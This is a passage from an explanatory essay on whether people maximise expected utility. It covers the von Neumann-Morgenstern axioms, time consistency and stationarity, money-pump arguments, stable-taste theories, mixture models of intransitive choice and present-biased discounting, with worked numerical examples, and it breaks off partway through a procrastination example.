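# Whether people maximise expected utility over time, and whether each choice they make is an optimisation

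## What the axioms ask of one choice and of choices over time

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk in economics and decision theory. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four fairly modest conditions, called axioms, she acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a single utility function, whether or not she intends to.

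Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long argued about whether real people maximise expected utility, and they tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether a person's choices over many years serve one utility function. The second is whether a single choice is the best option by some ranking she holds when she makes it, even if she wanted something else last week. The answer to the first can be no while the answer to the second is yes.

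### The four axioms

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. Many economists use "preference" to mean choice itself, so preferring tea means picking it. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), use it to mean a judgment that one option is better, which explains the choice.

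Whether preference means choice or judgment matters for completeness. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Plenty of people have no view on which is better, and that is different from finding them equally good. If preference is choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person who must pick will pick something, but if preference is judgment, completeness is a substantive claim that may well be false.

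Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A car buyer might violate this (the example is slightly adapted from another in the encyclopedia). She compares cars A and B mainly on speed and favours B, and compares B and C mainly on safety and favours C. But she compares A and C mainly on looks and favours A, whereas transitivity requires her to favour C.

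The continuity axiom requires that if a person ranks A below B and B below C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Let A be death, B the status quo and C a gain of $10. Many people who insist that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they dropped. Not everyone finds this decisive. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone who prefers green socks to red ones but would not give up any chance of immortality to get them, which hardly seems irrational. Dropping continuity changes the theory only mildly, though. Melvin Hausner showed in 1952 that without it, a person maximises a list of expected utilities in order of importance, and looks at a lower one only to break ties in those above it.

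The remaining axiom, independence, has caused by far the most trouble. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a machine that gives tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives coffee on heads and water on tails. Both machines give water on tails, so the water should not affect the choice.

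### Building a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem runs in both directions. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

where the Os are the possible outcomes of L and the ps are their probabilities.

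The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to show where a utility function comes from. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That order doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 3/4, because the lottery she finds equally good has expected utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

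Suppose she can have either a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam or a ticket with a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and she has never compared the two. Bangkok is as good to her as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so by independence she can put that lottery in Bangkok's place. The coin toss then becomes a 1/2 × 3/4 = 37.5% chance of Cardiff, assuming she treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble as one gamble with the multiplied odds. The ticket gives her a 40% chance, so she has to prefer it if she obeys the axioms, and one indifference point was enough to predict this.

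The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4, the coin toss 2.5 and the ticket 2.6, and her choices stay the same. For the same reason, we cannot use the numbers to tell whether Cardiff would mean more to her than to her neighbour.

The theorem describes a pattern of preferences, and the utilities summarise that pattern. Our traveller didn't calculate any utilities, and the same function fits whether she chooses by habit, by gut feeling or with a spreadsheet, as long as her preferences satisfy the axioms. Utility in this sense also doesn't measure how well her life goes. Someone who gives her savings to strangers may be maximising her utility function, because the function summarises what she cares about, including strangers.

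It also follows that a single odd-looking choice is almost never evidence against the theory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who takes £100 for sure over a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. If her utilities for £0, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8, less than the 1 she gets for certain, so her cautious choice fits the theory. Only combinations of choices can break the axioms. The theorem remains true even when people break them, because it applies only to people who satisfy the axioms.

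### From one moment to many

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested placing all the events under comparison at one standard moment, to avoid dealing with preferences between different periods of the future. Their theorem therefore concerns preferences at an instant. A person could satisfy all four axioms at noon and again at midnight, but with a different utility function.

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms does involve a series of choices. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with C. She pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has C again but three pence less, and this "money pump" could continue until she has no money left. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, this works only if she never looks ahead. If she knows which offers are coming, she will reason backwards from the last one.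 At that point she would swap A for C, so accepting the second offer would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she stops at B, having paid one penny for a swap she wanted.

A more elaborate sequence of offers does make her lose money. She starts with A and can either pay a penny to lock it in or go on. If she goes on, she can take B or go on again to a final choice between A and C. She would choose C at the end, so in the middle she would take B, which she prefers to C. At the start, she is therefore in effect choosing between B and A minus a penny. She pays the penny, although she could have kept A for free by going on twice and then choosing it. The textbook adds that almost every violation of the axioms leads to some avoidable loss of this kind. That is a reason to think that violations are irrational, but not that they are rare. The argument also assumes that her preferences stay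 the same while the offers arrive, which none of the four axioms guarantees.

Even a single gamble can take time to resolve. Pope and Selten (2010) describe someone who must decide now about a business venture that will bring a gain or a loss only ten periods later. She may care a good deal about how long she must wait to find out which, but a list of outcomes and probabilities omits this. The economists Kreps and Porteus extended the framework to lotteries that record when the uncertainty ends. Pope and Selten call this extension a breakthrough but object to the version of utility that Kreps and Porteus built on it.

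For dated rewards without risk, the cleanest account of what has to hold across time is that of the economist Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*. It is easiest to see with three questions to the same person:

- The near question, today: $100 today, or $105 in a week?
- The distant question, also today: $100 in four weeks, or $105 in five?
- The repeat question, four weeks from now: $100 at once, or $105 a week later?

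Her preferences are stationary if, at any given moment, delaying both rewards by the same amount does not change her ranking, so her near and distant answers agree. They are time invariant if, on every date, she judges rewards in the same way by how far off they are, so her near and repeat answers agree. They are time consistent if her ranking of two dated rewards does not depend on when she is asked, so her distant and repeat answers agree.

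Any two of the conditions imply the third. If the near answer matches both the distant answer and the repeat answer, then the distant and repeat answers match each other, and the same reasoning applies to the other two pairings. The general proof uses this reasoning in symbols. Here (x, t+a) ~ (y, t+b) means that the person is indifferent between x at date t+a and y at date t+b, and s is some other date. The proof starts from that indifference, as she judges it at t.

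- Time invariance makes it equivalent to (x, s+a) ~ (y, s+b) judged at s. Stationarity makes that equivalent to (x, t+a) ~ (y, t+b) judged at s. So her judgments at t and s agree about the same dated rewards, which is time consistency.
- Time consistency makes it equivalent to (x, t+a) ~ (y, t+b) judged at s. Stationarity makes that equivalent to (x, s+a) ~ (y, s+b) judged at s, which gives time invariance.
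- Time invariance makes it equivalent to (x, s+a) ~ (y, s+b) judged at s. Time consistency makes that equivalent to the same indifference judged at t, which gives stationarity.

Many people take $100 today over $105 next week, yet say today that they would wait the extra week if the dates were four and five weeks away. This is usually called present bias, meaning that people give extra weight to what happens immediately, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. Someone who chooses this way violates stationarity, but that alone doesn't show that she will abandon her plan and take the $100 when week four arrives. That common inference also assumes that her preferences are time invariant, an assumption Halevy tested by asking students all three kinds of question.

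Time consistency can hold even when stationarity and time invariance both fail. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) proves this for groups whose members discount the future at different rates. In a made-up two-person household, one member values a reward a week away at 90% of its worth today, the other values it at 50%, and they start with equal say. Jointly they value next week's money at 70%, so today they want about $143 next week in place of $100 now. Over longer delays the impatient member's valuation shrinks to almost nothing, so the joint valuation depends mostly on the patient member. Today, they would therefore accept only about $116 in week five in place of $100 in week four. If in week four they use the weights that their original plan implied for that date, they will still want $116. They then carry out their plan, though their preferences are neither stationary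 nor time invariant.

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, thinks there was never much reason to accept stationarity. Suppose a man likes wine now and then but not daily. He had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows that he will have some nine days from now. He wants wine today and does not want wine in ten days. Stationarity fails, but when day ten comes he will agree with his earlier preference. Time invariance fails too, because its definition compares "wine now" on two dates and ignores what he drank the day before. Schwarz argues that the definitions rest on an unstated assumption that the value of a reward does not depend on what comes before and after it, whereas Halevy states that he imposes no such restriction. Schwarz seems right where the rewards are things like wine or holidays. If preferences range over whole histories, including the past,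 then time invariance and time consistency together no longer imply stationarity. What comes before and after probably matters less with small sums of money, though not to someone who is out of cash that week.

To maximise one utility function over her life, a person needs to satisfy the four axioms at each moment. She also needs time consistency, applied to lotteries over whole courses of life, so that she ranks what could happen the same way on Friday as she did on Monday. She does not need stationarity. The time conditions alone do not imply expected utility. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) extends Halevy's reasoning to rewards that arrive at a random date, and derives ways of valuing them that are time consistent but differ from the usual expected discounted utility.

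### Three strengths of "this choice was an optimisation"

Back to the single choice. "She picked the best option by her own lights" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

(a) The option was top of some ranking of what was on offer.

(b) That ranking did not depend on the menu: adding or removing other options would have left the order of the rest unchanged.

(c) The ranking also obeyed independence, so that (with continuity in the background) she was maximising expected utility.

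Claim (a) is trivially true if "some ranking" means any ranking that an observer can write down, because the observer can put whatever she picks first. It has content only if it means that she had an order of preference at that moment and her choice followed from it. One choice can't show this, since a person with no view about literacy and long life will also pick something if someone presses her.

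The car buyer shows how (a) can hold without (b). She ranks cars by speed when choosing between A and B, by safety when choosing between B and C, and by looks when choosing between A and C. Each time, she takes the top car by the ranking she is using. But no single order of the three cars yields all her choices, because her ranking changes with the pair she is choosing from.

Someone can satisfy (a) and (b) but not (c). *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* borrows an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would slightly rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a coin for it, because that is fair. The expected utility of the toss is the average of u(Ben gets it) and u(Abbie gets it), which can't exceed the larger of the two, so no utilities for those two outcomes fit her preferences. She violates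 independence because "Ben for certain" is a half-and-half mix of Ben with Ben, while the toss is a half-and-half mix of Abbie with Ben. Since she prefers Ben to Abbie, she ought to find the first mix at least as good as the second.

Her choices still follow a fixed ranking, with the coin first, Ben second and Abbie third. Offered all three, she takes the coin, and if the coin is removed, she takes Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that, for any finite set of options, if a person's preferences are complete and transitive, the options can be numbered so that the person always prefers the one with the higher number. Independence isn't required. The mother's numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, and she maximises them every time, but they aren't expected utilities. They represent only the order of her preferences, so averaging them is pointless. For example, an even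 chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the result. The choices that Maurice Allais devised against independence in the 1950s likewise count against (c) but not against (a) or (b).

A common way to rescue (c) is to redescribe the outcomes. "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is arguably a different and better outcome than "Ben gets the treat", and once the mother's options are described that way, utilities can fit her choices again. *VNM expected utility theory* regards this as the natural repair but acknowledges a drawback, since the theorem assumes that the source of the randomness doesn't itself matter to the person. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way. If the comparison really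 changes how the buyer sees car A, the description of the option should include that, and if it doesn't, her ranking of A shouldn't change. Both moves are reasonable in particular cases, but without limits on redescription, every conceivable pattern of choice satisfies (b) and (c), and neither claim has any content. Evidence against either claim therefore always depends on how the options are described, and much of the dispute over the experiments is about which descriptions are fair.

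Each of the three claims is about a single moment of choice, so a person might satisfy (c) every time she chooses and still undo on Friday what she arranged on Monday.

There are roughly four views about whether people maximise utility. One is that each person has a single lasting utility function, and that her departures from it are mistakes. Another is that every choice is optimal under the person's preferences at that moment, but those preferences change over time. A third is that each choice is the best a person can make with limited attention and thinking time. The fourth is that many choices maximise nothing, because the person had no ranking of the options until an observer wrote one down for her.

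## The view that a person has one lasting utility function and makes mistakes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to assume that tastes stay the same over time and are much the same from one person to the next, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skills and information. At sixty, a person may listen to different music than at twenty, wear different clothes, or have come to depend on a drink in the evening. Stigler and Becker thought economists were far too quick to explain such differences by a change of taste, which can account for any behaviour and so lets them stop looking for causes. They admitted that nobody could prove their assumption directly, but argued that it explains more than assuming that tastes change.

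On this view, each person has one lasting utility function but sometimes makes choices that depart from it, and those choices are mistakes.

### How stable tastes can produce changing behaviour

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people want things that they produce from market goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. The price of such a thing is what it costs the person to produce one more unit of it. For example, suppose an hour of someone's time is worth $30, and as a novice she gets one unit of musical enjoyment from an hour of listening. A unit then costs her $30. After years of listening have trained her ear, she gets three units from an hour, so a unit costs $10. She now consumes more musical enjoyment for the same reason that she would eat more apples if they got cheaper.

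By contrast, each dose of heroin makes later doses less effective, so euphoria becomes more expensive with use. Suppose a unit of euphoria used to take one dose and now takes two. If the user wants euphoria badly enough to cut back only from ten units to eight, she goes from ten doses to sixteen. She takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though her tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that a tax would hardly reduce addicts' use of heroin, while a similar rise in the cost of a beneficial habit like music would reduce that habit a good deal. Less plausibly, they also conclude that a user who foresaw all the consequences is better off than she would be if someone had kept her from heroin.

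They also explain habit, advertising and fashion without assuming that tastes change. Comparing shops takes time, so it is often best to go back to the same one. Older people adapt less to a new environment because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. An advertisement changes what a buyer believes a product will do for her, and a new fashion means that last year's coat no longer brings her the distinction she has always wanted.

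Some of these explanations are good, but they show only that stable tastes could produce the behaviour. Changing tastes could produce it too. For example, people might listen to more music because hearing it makes them like it more. The paper also leaves out risk, so it has no bearing on claim (c), that people maximise expected utility. It mentions time preference only in a footnote, which says that stable tastes, applied consistently, imply that people don't discount the future at all. This is hard to believe of people with credit-card debt.

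### Preferences over whole histories

Many apparent reversals of preference disappear when we consider more than one moment at a time. Suppose someone orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday from the same menu. If her preferences are about single dinners, she has reversed them, but if they are about whole weeks, she may just like variety. On Sunday she would have preferred fish then lamb to fish twice, and on Tuesday she still does. A lasting utility function requires only that preferences like this one stay the same, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't limit what an outcome may include.

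Some people's choices can't all be explained as maximising one lasting utility function. Suppose a dieter plans on Sunday to go a week without cake, eats some on Wednesday, and wishes on Thursday that she hadn't, though she has learned nothing new about cake since Sunday. She ranks the cakeless week higher on both Sunday and Thursday, so either she ranked it lower on Wednesday or she made a mistake.

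This idea can also be taken too far. *On expected utility* (Carlsmith 2022) considers someone who pays a dollar to trade an apple for an orange, another dollar to trade the orange for a pear, and a third to trade the pear for an apple. We could avoid calling her preferences circular by saying that she preferred oranges to apples at first, then pears to oranges, then apples to pears. Carlsmith answers that a utility function may fit what she did without being hers. If someone took his money in this way, he could claim that he just likes it when fruit changes hands, but he doubts that this would be true. The charge that the optimisation claim is empty starts from cases like this one. We have reason to believe that someone has a preference over histories when something besides the choices themselves supports it, as the diner's remark on Sunday does.

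### The simplest model of mistakes

On this view, a person's choices depart from her lasting utility function only through error. In the simplest model, a person choosing between two options picks the one she likes less with probability e, independently each time, where e is less than one half.

Suppose e is 0.1 and we ask her the same question twice. She answers in line with her preference both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and against it both times with probability 0.01. In the remaining 18% of cases she switches, although her preference has not changed. The chance of a switch is 2e(1 − e), so we can also infer from an 18% switching rate that e is 0.1.

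Slips can also make transitive preferences look circular. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and answers one question about each pair. Her answers form a circle if only the A–C answer is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, or if only the A–C answer is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So she will appear to have circular preferences 9% of the time.

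The model is testable because it rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose independence implies that anyone who prefers the safer option in one question should also prefer it in another, and that 60% of people prefer the safer option in both. With e at 0.1, the share who choose it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% in each question. Random slips move the share towards one half but never past it, even if one question is harder and has a higher error rate, as the more elaborate true-and-error model allows. So if most people choose the safer option in one question and the riskier one in the other, random slips are not the reason. Defenders of a single utility function then have to say that people make the same mistake in the same direction, perhaps because they misapply a principle they accept. Experiments in which people revise choices that break an axiom are relevant to that claim.

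On this view, a person's ranking doesn't depend on the menu and obeys all four axioms, so it meets the requirements for a ranking in (b) and (c). But when she makes a mistake, she doesn't choose the top option, so even (a) is false for that choice.

### Why anyone's preferences should obey the axioms

The best-known reason to think a coherent ranking underlies people's choices is the money pump, which cost Carlsmith's fruit trader three dollars. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a more lifelike example, in which a professor in 1955 wavers between rank and pay and loses $60 to a crooked dean by changing contracts three times.

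Looking ahead would protect her from the dean, but not in the version where she can pay at the start to lock in what she already has. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump and shows that, with a long enough series of offers, she would pay over $1,000,000 for something she could have kept for free. Her first payment is sensible given what she expects to do later, so he blames the preferences that lead her to expect it.

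He then builds similar traps for the other axioms.

**Completeness.** Suppose she has an apple, can't say whether she would rather have an orange, and a penny or two either way doesn't settle it. Someone might swap her apple for an orange and then offer the apple back for a penny. But nothing forces her to accept, and if she is cautious she will refuse the first swap. Gustafsson therefore designs a trap for the cautious. She knows in advance that she will get up to four offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

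- Keep the apple for a penny, after which the offers stop.
- Keep the apple for two pence, after which the offers stop.
- Swap the apple for an orange.
- Swap the apple for an orange and pay a penny.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the apple for free. At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, she takes the orange, because refusing could leave her with the orange minus a penny and can't get her anything she likes better than the orange. At the second, she is in effect choosing between the orange and the apple minus two pence, and she might choose either. At the first, she pays the penny, because refusing could cost her two pence and can't get her anything she prefers to the apple minus a penny.

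Gustafsson says this only requires that a person would form an opinion about any two things if she compared them, not that she already has one about every pair. A calculator can similarly add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

**Transitivity.** Someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Her preferences don't yet form a circle, because she is indifferent in two of the comparisons. If the first lump is free and each further lump costs a penny, she prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same and one is cheaper. She prefers two to three for the same reason. But she will pay two pence to have three instead of one. Her preferences now form a circle, and the Upfront Money Pump works on her.

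**Independence.** Someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, where she will have an even chance of $3 million. Her overall chance of $3 million is therefore one in three. But she knows that if she reaches the second round, someone will offer her $1 million for certain instead and she will accept, which turns her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the original ticket, so she pays a small fee now to cancel the later offer, though she could have ignored it for free.

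For **Continuity**, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. A person who would refuse any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove such a risk, no matter how small it gets. He thinks this is irrational too, but grants that it may be less obvious.

The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for the form of independence that the theorem needs assumes both. Someone who is happy to have gaps in her preferences therefore has to be persuaded first that she shouldn't have them.

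### Two ways to resist

She could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then keep to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. In the lock-in case this works, because she keeps A and pays nothing. Gustafsson objects that at the last step she prefers C to A, all things considered, so keeping to the plan means taking what she likes less. Defenders of resolute choice can point out that she still does better than if she had never made the plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to make the plan, but that by the last step, abandoning it would give her C, which she prefers, rather than lead her to pay a penny.

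He doesn't clearly win this exchange, since many people would call it reasonable to stick to a plan that has served them well. But the planner is a problem for anyone who says that every choice is an optimisation. She avoids the loss because her last choice is not the one she ranks highest at that moment, so (a) is false of that choice.

The other objection comes from Schwarz, who asked in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) whether such arguments work without any assumptions about what a person wants. He sees two problems. First, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery between outcomes, but some lotteries make no sense if an outcome includes everything the person cares about. For example, nobody can give Ben the outcome "Ben gets the treat after a fair coin toss" for certain without a toss. Second, the money pumps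 need the same outcome to turn up at several points in a series of choices, but it may not be the same outcome if the person cares about how they got there.

This is a problem for the view that people have one lasting utility function, because its two main supports conflict. To explain away reversals, its defenders include a person's whole history in the outcomes. But someone who traded her way back to an apple has a different history from someone who never gave it up, so the money pump may not have returned her to where she started. Gustafsson's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to care about the difference, and he holds that it isn't rational to care about having been able to keep A for free. He may well be right, but this is an assumption about what people may rationally want, and Schwarz asked for an argument without such an assumption.

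Schwarz sketches a repair that starts with someone who cares only about having more money, so that her outcomes are simple. A decision rule that leads her to lose money she could have kept is a bad rule for her, so it can't be the right rule for everyone. Perhaps only expected utility maximisation passes this test for gambles over money. If so, it is probably the simplest general rule that does. He leaves many details open and ends by asking whether anyone has tried to work them out.

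### What people ought to do and what they do

Even if these arguments succeed completely, they would show that people ought to have coherent preferences, not that people have them. Gustafsson says he doesn't claim that money pumps are likely to arise, or that coherent preferences are useful. Few people ever meet someone who exploits their preferences as the dean in his example does, so most are unlikely to learn coherence from such losses. Carlsmith also treats the theorems as a description of ideally rational choice.

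The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* observes that people sometimes calculate expected utilities and guard their goals against change, and at other times follow friends, roles, traditions or whims. It tentatively suggests that people who take the expected utility maximiser as a role model become more like one. If so, coherent choices by someone who has studied decision theory may reflect what she learned and reveal little about other people.

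The norm matters to the description in one respect, the use of the word "mistake". Someone who breaks an axiom, notices, and wants to change her choice has made a mistake by her own standards. Someone who notices but stands by her choice may still be irrational, if Gustafsson is right, but she chose what she preferred. Describing her as having a utility function and making errors would therefore misdescribe her preferences.

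## The view that each choice is an optimisation by preferences that change

On this view, people maximise at every moment, but what they maximise changes with their preferences. Someone whose choices conflict may therefore have picked what she liked best each time, without making a mistake.

### A ranking that depends on the day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a doctoral student called Jim who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After 30 offers of each pair, she has chosen A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times. Her preferences seem circular, and Jim starts to doubt her rationality.

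She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, and the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library, and the order is B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, and the order is C, A, B. So A is nearer than B on two of the three days, as B is nearer than C and C is nearer than A. Each choice follows a transitive ranking, but no single ranking could produce them all. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in voting in the eighteenth century. If three voters have these three rankings, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

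Regenwetter and colleagues turn the example into what they call a mixture model. At any moment, a person has one transitive ranking of the options, and each possible ranking has some probability of being hers. The probability that she chooses x over y, written P(xy), is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. Jim's adviser has one of three rankings, each with probability 1/3, and two of them put A above B, so P(AB) = 2/3.

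It may look as if such a model could fit any choices whatever, since we can assume any rankings with any probabilities. But it can't. Take any ranking of x, y and z and give it a point if x is above y, give it another point if y is above z, and take away a point if x is above z. A ranking that earns both points must also have x above z, so it loses one again. No ranking can therefore score more than 1, and neither can an average over many rankings. That average is the left-hand side of the triangle inequality:

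P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

For Jim's adviser, this gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she only just passes. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. That gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so Bob's adviser fails. He ranks B above A at most 10% of the time and C above B at most 10% of the time, so he must have the ranking A, B, C at least 80% of the time. He should then choose A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that distance can't explain his choices, wherever he teaches.

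Most people would guess that Bob's adviser is the more consistent of the two, and he is, on the view that people have one lasting ranking and sometimes slip. His choices are exactly what we would get if he ranked the places A, B, C, slipped 10% of the time on two of the pairs and slipped 30% of the time on the third. Jim's adviser doesn't fit that view. Someone with one lasting ranking who slips less than half the time will usually choose the option she ranks higher, so her majority choices can't form a circle, but the majority choices of Jim's adviser do. The view that preferences change fits Jim's adviser and not Bob's, so we can use the frequencies of people's choices to decide between the two views.

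The mixture model is also easier to refute than a lasting ranking with slips. If we picked the three probabilities at random, they would break a triangle inequality, and so rule out the mixture model, one time in three. They would rule out a lasting ranking with slips one time in four. Regenwetter and colleagues explain in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) that with up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities fit some mixture of rankings. With six or more, the probabilities have to satisfy further conditions.

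All this assumes that the chance of having a given ranking doesn't depend on which pair is on offer. Without that assumption, the model would fit any pattern of choices. The car buyer, whose criterion changes with the pair, chooses C over B, B over A and A over C. If she did so every time, the left-hand side would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the worst possible score. So the mixture model implies claim (b), that the ranking behind a choice doesn't depend on the menu. It also implies that adding an option to a menu never makes another option more likely to be chosen.

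One could object that the preferences of Jim's adviser don't really change, since she wants a short walk on both Monday and Friday. Stigler and Becker would have said, rightly, that her tastes are stable and only the effort of reaching each place varies. The mixture model doesn't explain why rankings vary. A clear case of changing preferences requires someone who disagrees with her earlier self about the same outcome, even though she has learned nothing new.

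### Present bias

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who makes the best plan she can for her future spending. He concluded that if she is free to reconsider the plan later, she generally won't stick to it, even if everything turns out as she expected.

Whether a person keeps to a plan depends on why they care more about some dates than others. Strotz imagined looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he gave that day a certain weight because it was his birthday, the weight would stay the same as the day approached, but if he gave it that weight because it was so many months away, the weight would probably rise. Discounting by distance never upsets a plan if the rate is constant. If each week of delay takes off the same percentage, the relative weight of two future weeks is the same whether they are near or far. Strotz saw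 no reason why people should naturally discount in this way.

The most widely used alternative has an odd history. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person at different times. Leaving out uncertainty, her utility at time t is

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …]

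where u is what she gets out of each period. The number δ is an ordinary discount factor for each period of delay. The number β, between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything that doesn't happen now. If β is 1, the formula reduces to discounting at a constant rate.

Suppose β = 0.6, δ = 1 and a period is a week, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. Then $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 next week is worth 0.6 × 110 = 66, so she takes the $100. If the $100 is four weeks away and the $110 five weeks away, they are worth 60 and 66, so she prefers to wait. But when the fourth week arrives, she will be choosing between 100 and 66, and she'll take the $100. Her preferences are time invariant in Halevy's sense, because the formula is the same on every date. Since they are time invariant but not stationary, they can't be time consistent.

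The formula discounts enjoyment, though, and people often get money and enjoy it at different times. We can count dollars as utility only if a person spends them when they arrive. Someone who can borrow cheaply ought to wait for the $110 and buy dinner tonight on her credit card, however impatient she is.

Spending shows the conflict better. Suppose she has $220 for three weeks, and her utility from each week is the logarithm of what she spends in it, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The best division is then proportional to the weights she gives the weeks. In week one the weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so she plans to spend $100, $60 and $60. In week two she has $120 left, but the weights for the two remaining weeks are now 1 and 0.6, so she spends $75 and leaves $45 for the last week. Each time she chose the best division by her preferences at that date, but by her week-one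 preferences the second division is worse than the even split she had planned.

Laibson treats such a person as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game against one another. Each self controls spending in its own period and chooses its best move, given what the later selves will do. In week one, our spender could put $60 into an account that requires a week's notice. Her self in week two could then give notice but couldn't withdraw the money until week three. Given her preferences in week one, this protection is worth about $3.80 to her. Gustafsson's traders also paid to avoid a choice they would otherwise make later, but they did so because their preferences broke the axioms, whereas our spender's preferences can satisfy all four axioms every week.

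Laibson compares assets that are hard to sell quickly to the goose that laid the golden eggs, because their owner does well in the long run but loses heavily by trying to cash in at once. Over two-thirds of the domestic assets of American households at the end of 1994 were of this kind, including pensions and houses. This is weak evidence that people want to restrain themselves since, as Laibson acknowledges, there are other reasons to hold these assets, such as high returns. More surprisingly, his model implies that easier borrowing can make people worse off, by removing the restraint these assets provide.

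### Whether she sees the change coming

Strotz called someone who doesn't foresee her changes of plan a spendthrift. Someone who does foresee them has two options. She can bind herself in advance, as Strotz did by having his university salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although this meant forgoing interest he could have used. Or she can choose the best plan among those she knows she will carry out.

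Foresight doesn't always help. If our spender can't lock money away, she will spend $100 in the first week whether or not she knows what she will do in the second. This result is specific to logarithmic utility.

Present bias can matter a great deal for unpleasant tasks. Ostapiuk (2019), in *Human Now versus Human over Time*, repeats an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. Asked on 1 February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, most would put it off. If people multiply the burden of future work by a factor β of 0.6, the two options feel like 4.2 and 4.8 hours in February, but like 7 and 4.8 hours on 1 April.

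Now suppose the job grows faster when neglected. It takes 7 hours if she does it this week, 10 next week, 15 in the third week and 22 in the fourth, when she can no longer put it off.

- **If she doesn't foresee her own delays,** she compares 7 hours now with 0.6 × 10 = 6 and decides to do it next week. Next week she compares 10 with 0.6 × 15 = 9 and puts it off again. In the third week she compares 15 with 13.2 and puts it off once more. She ends up working 22 hours.
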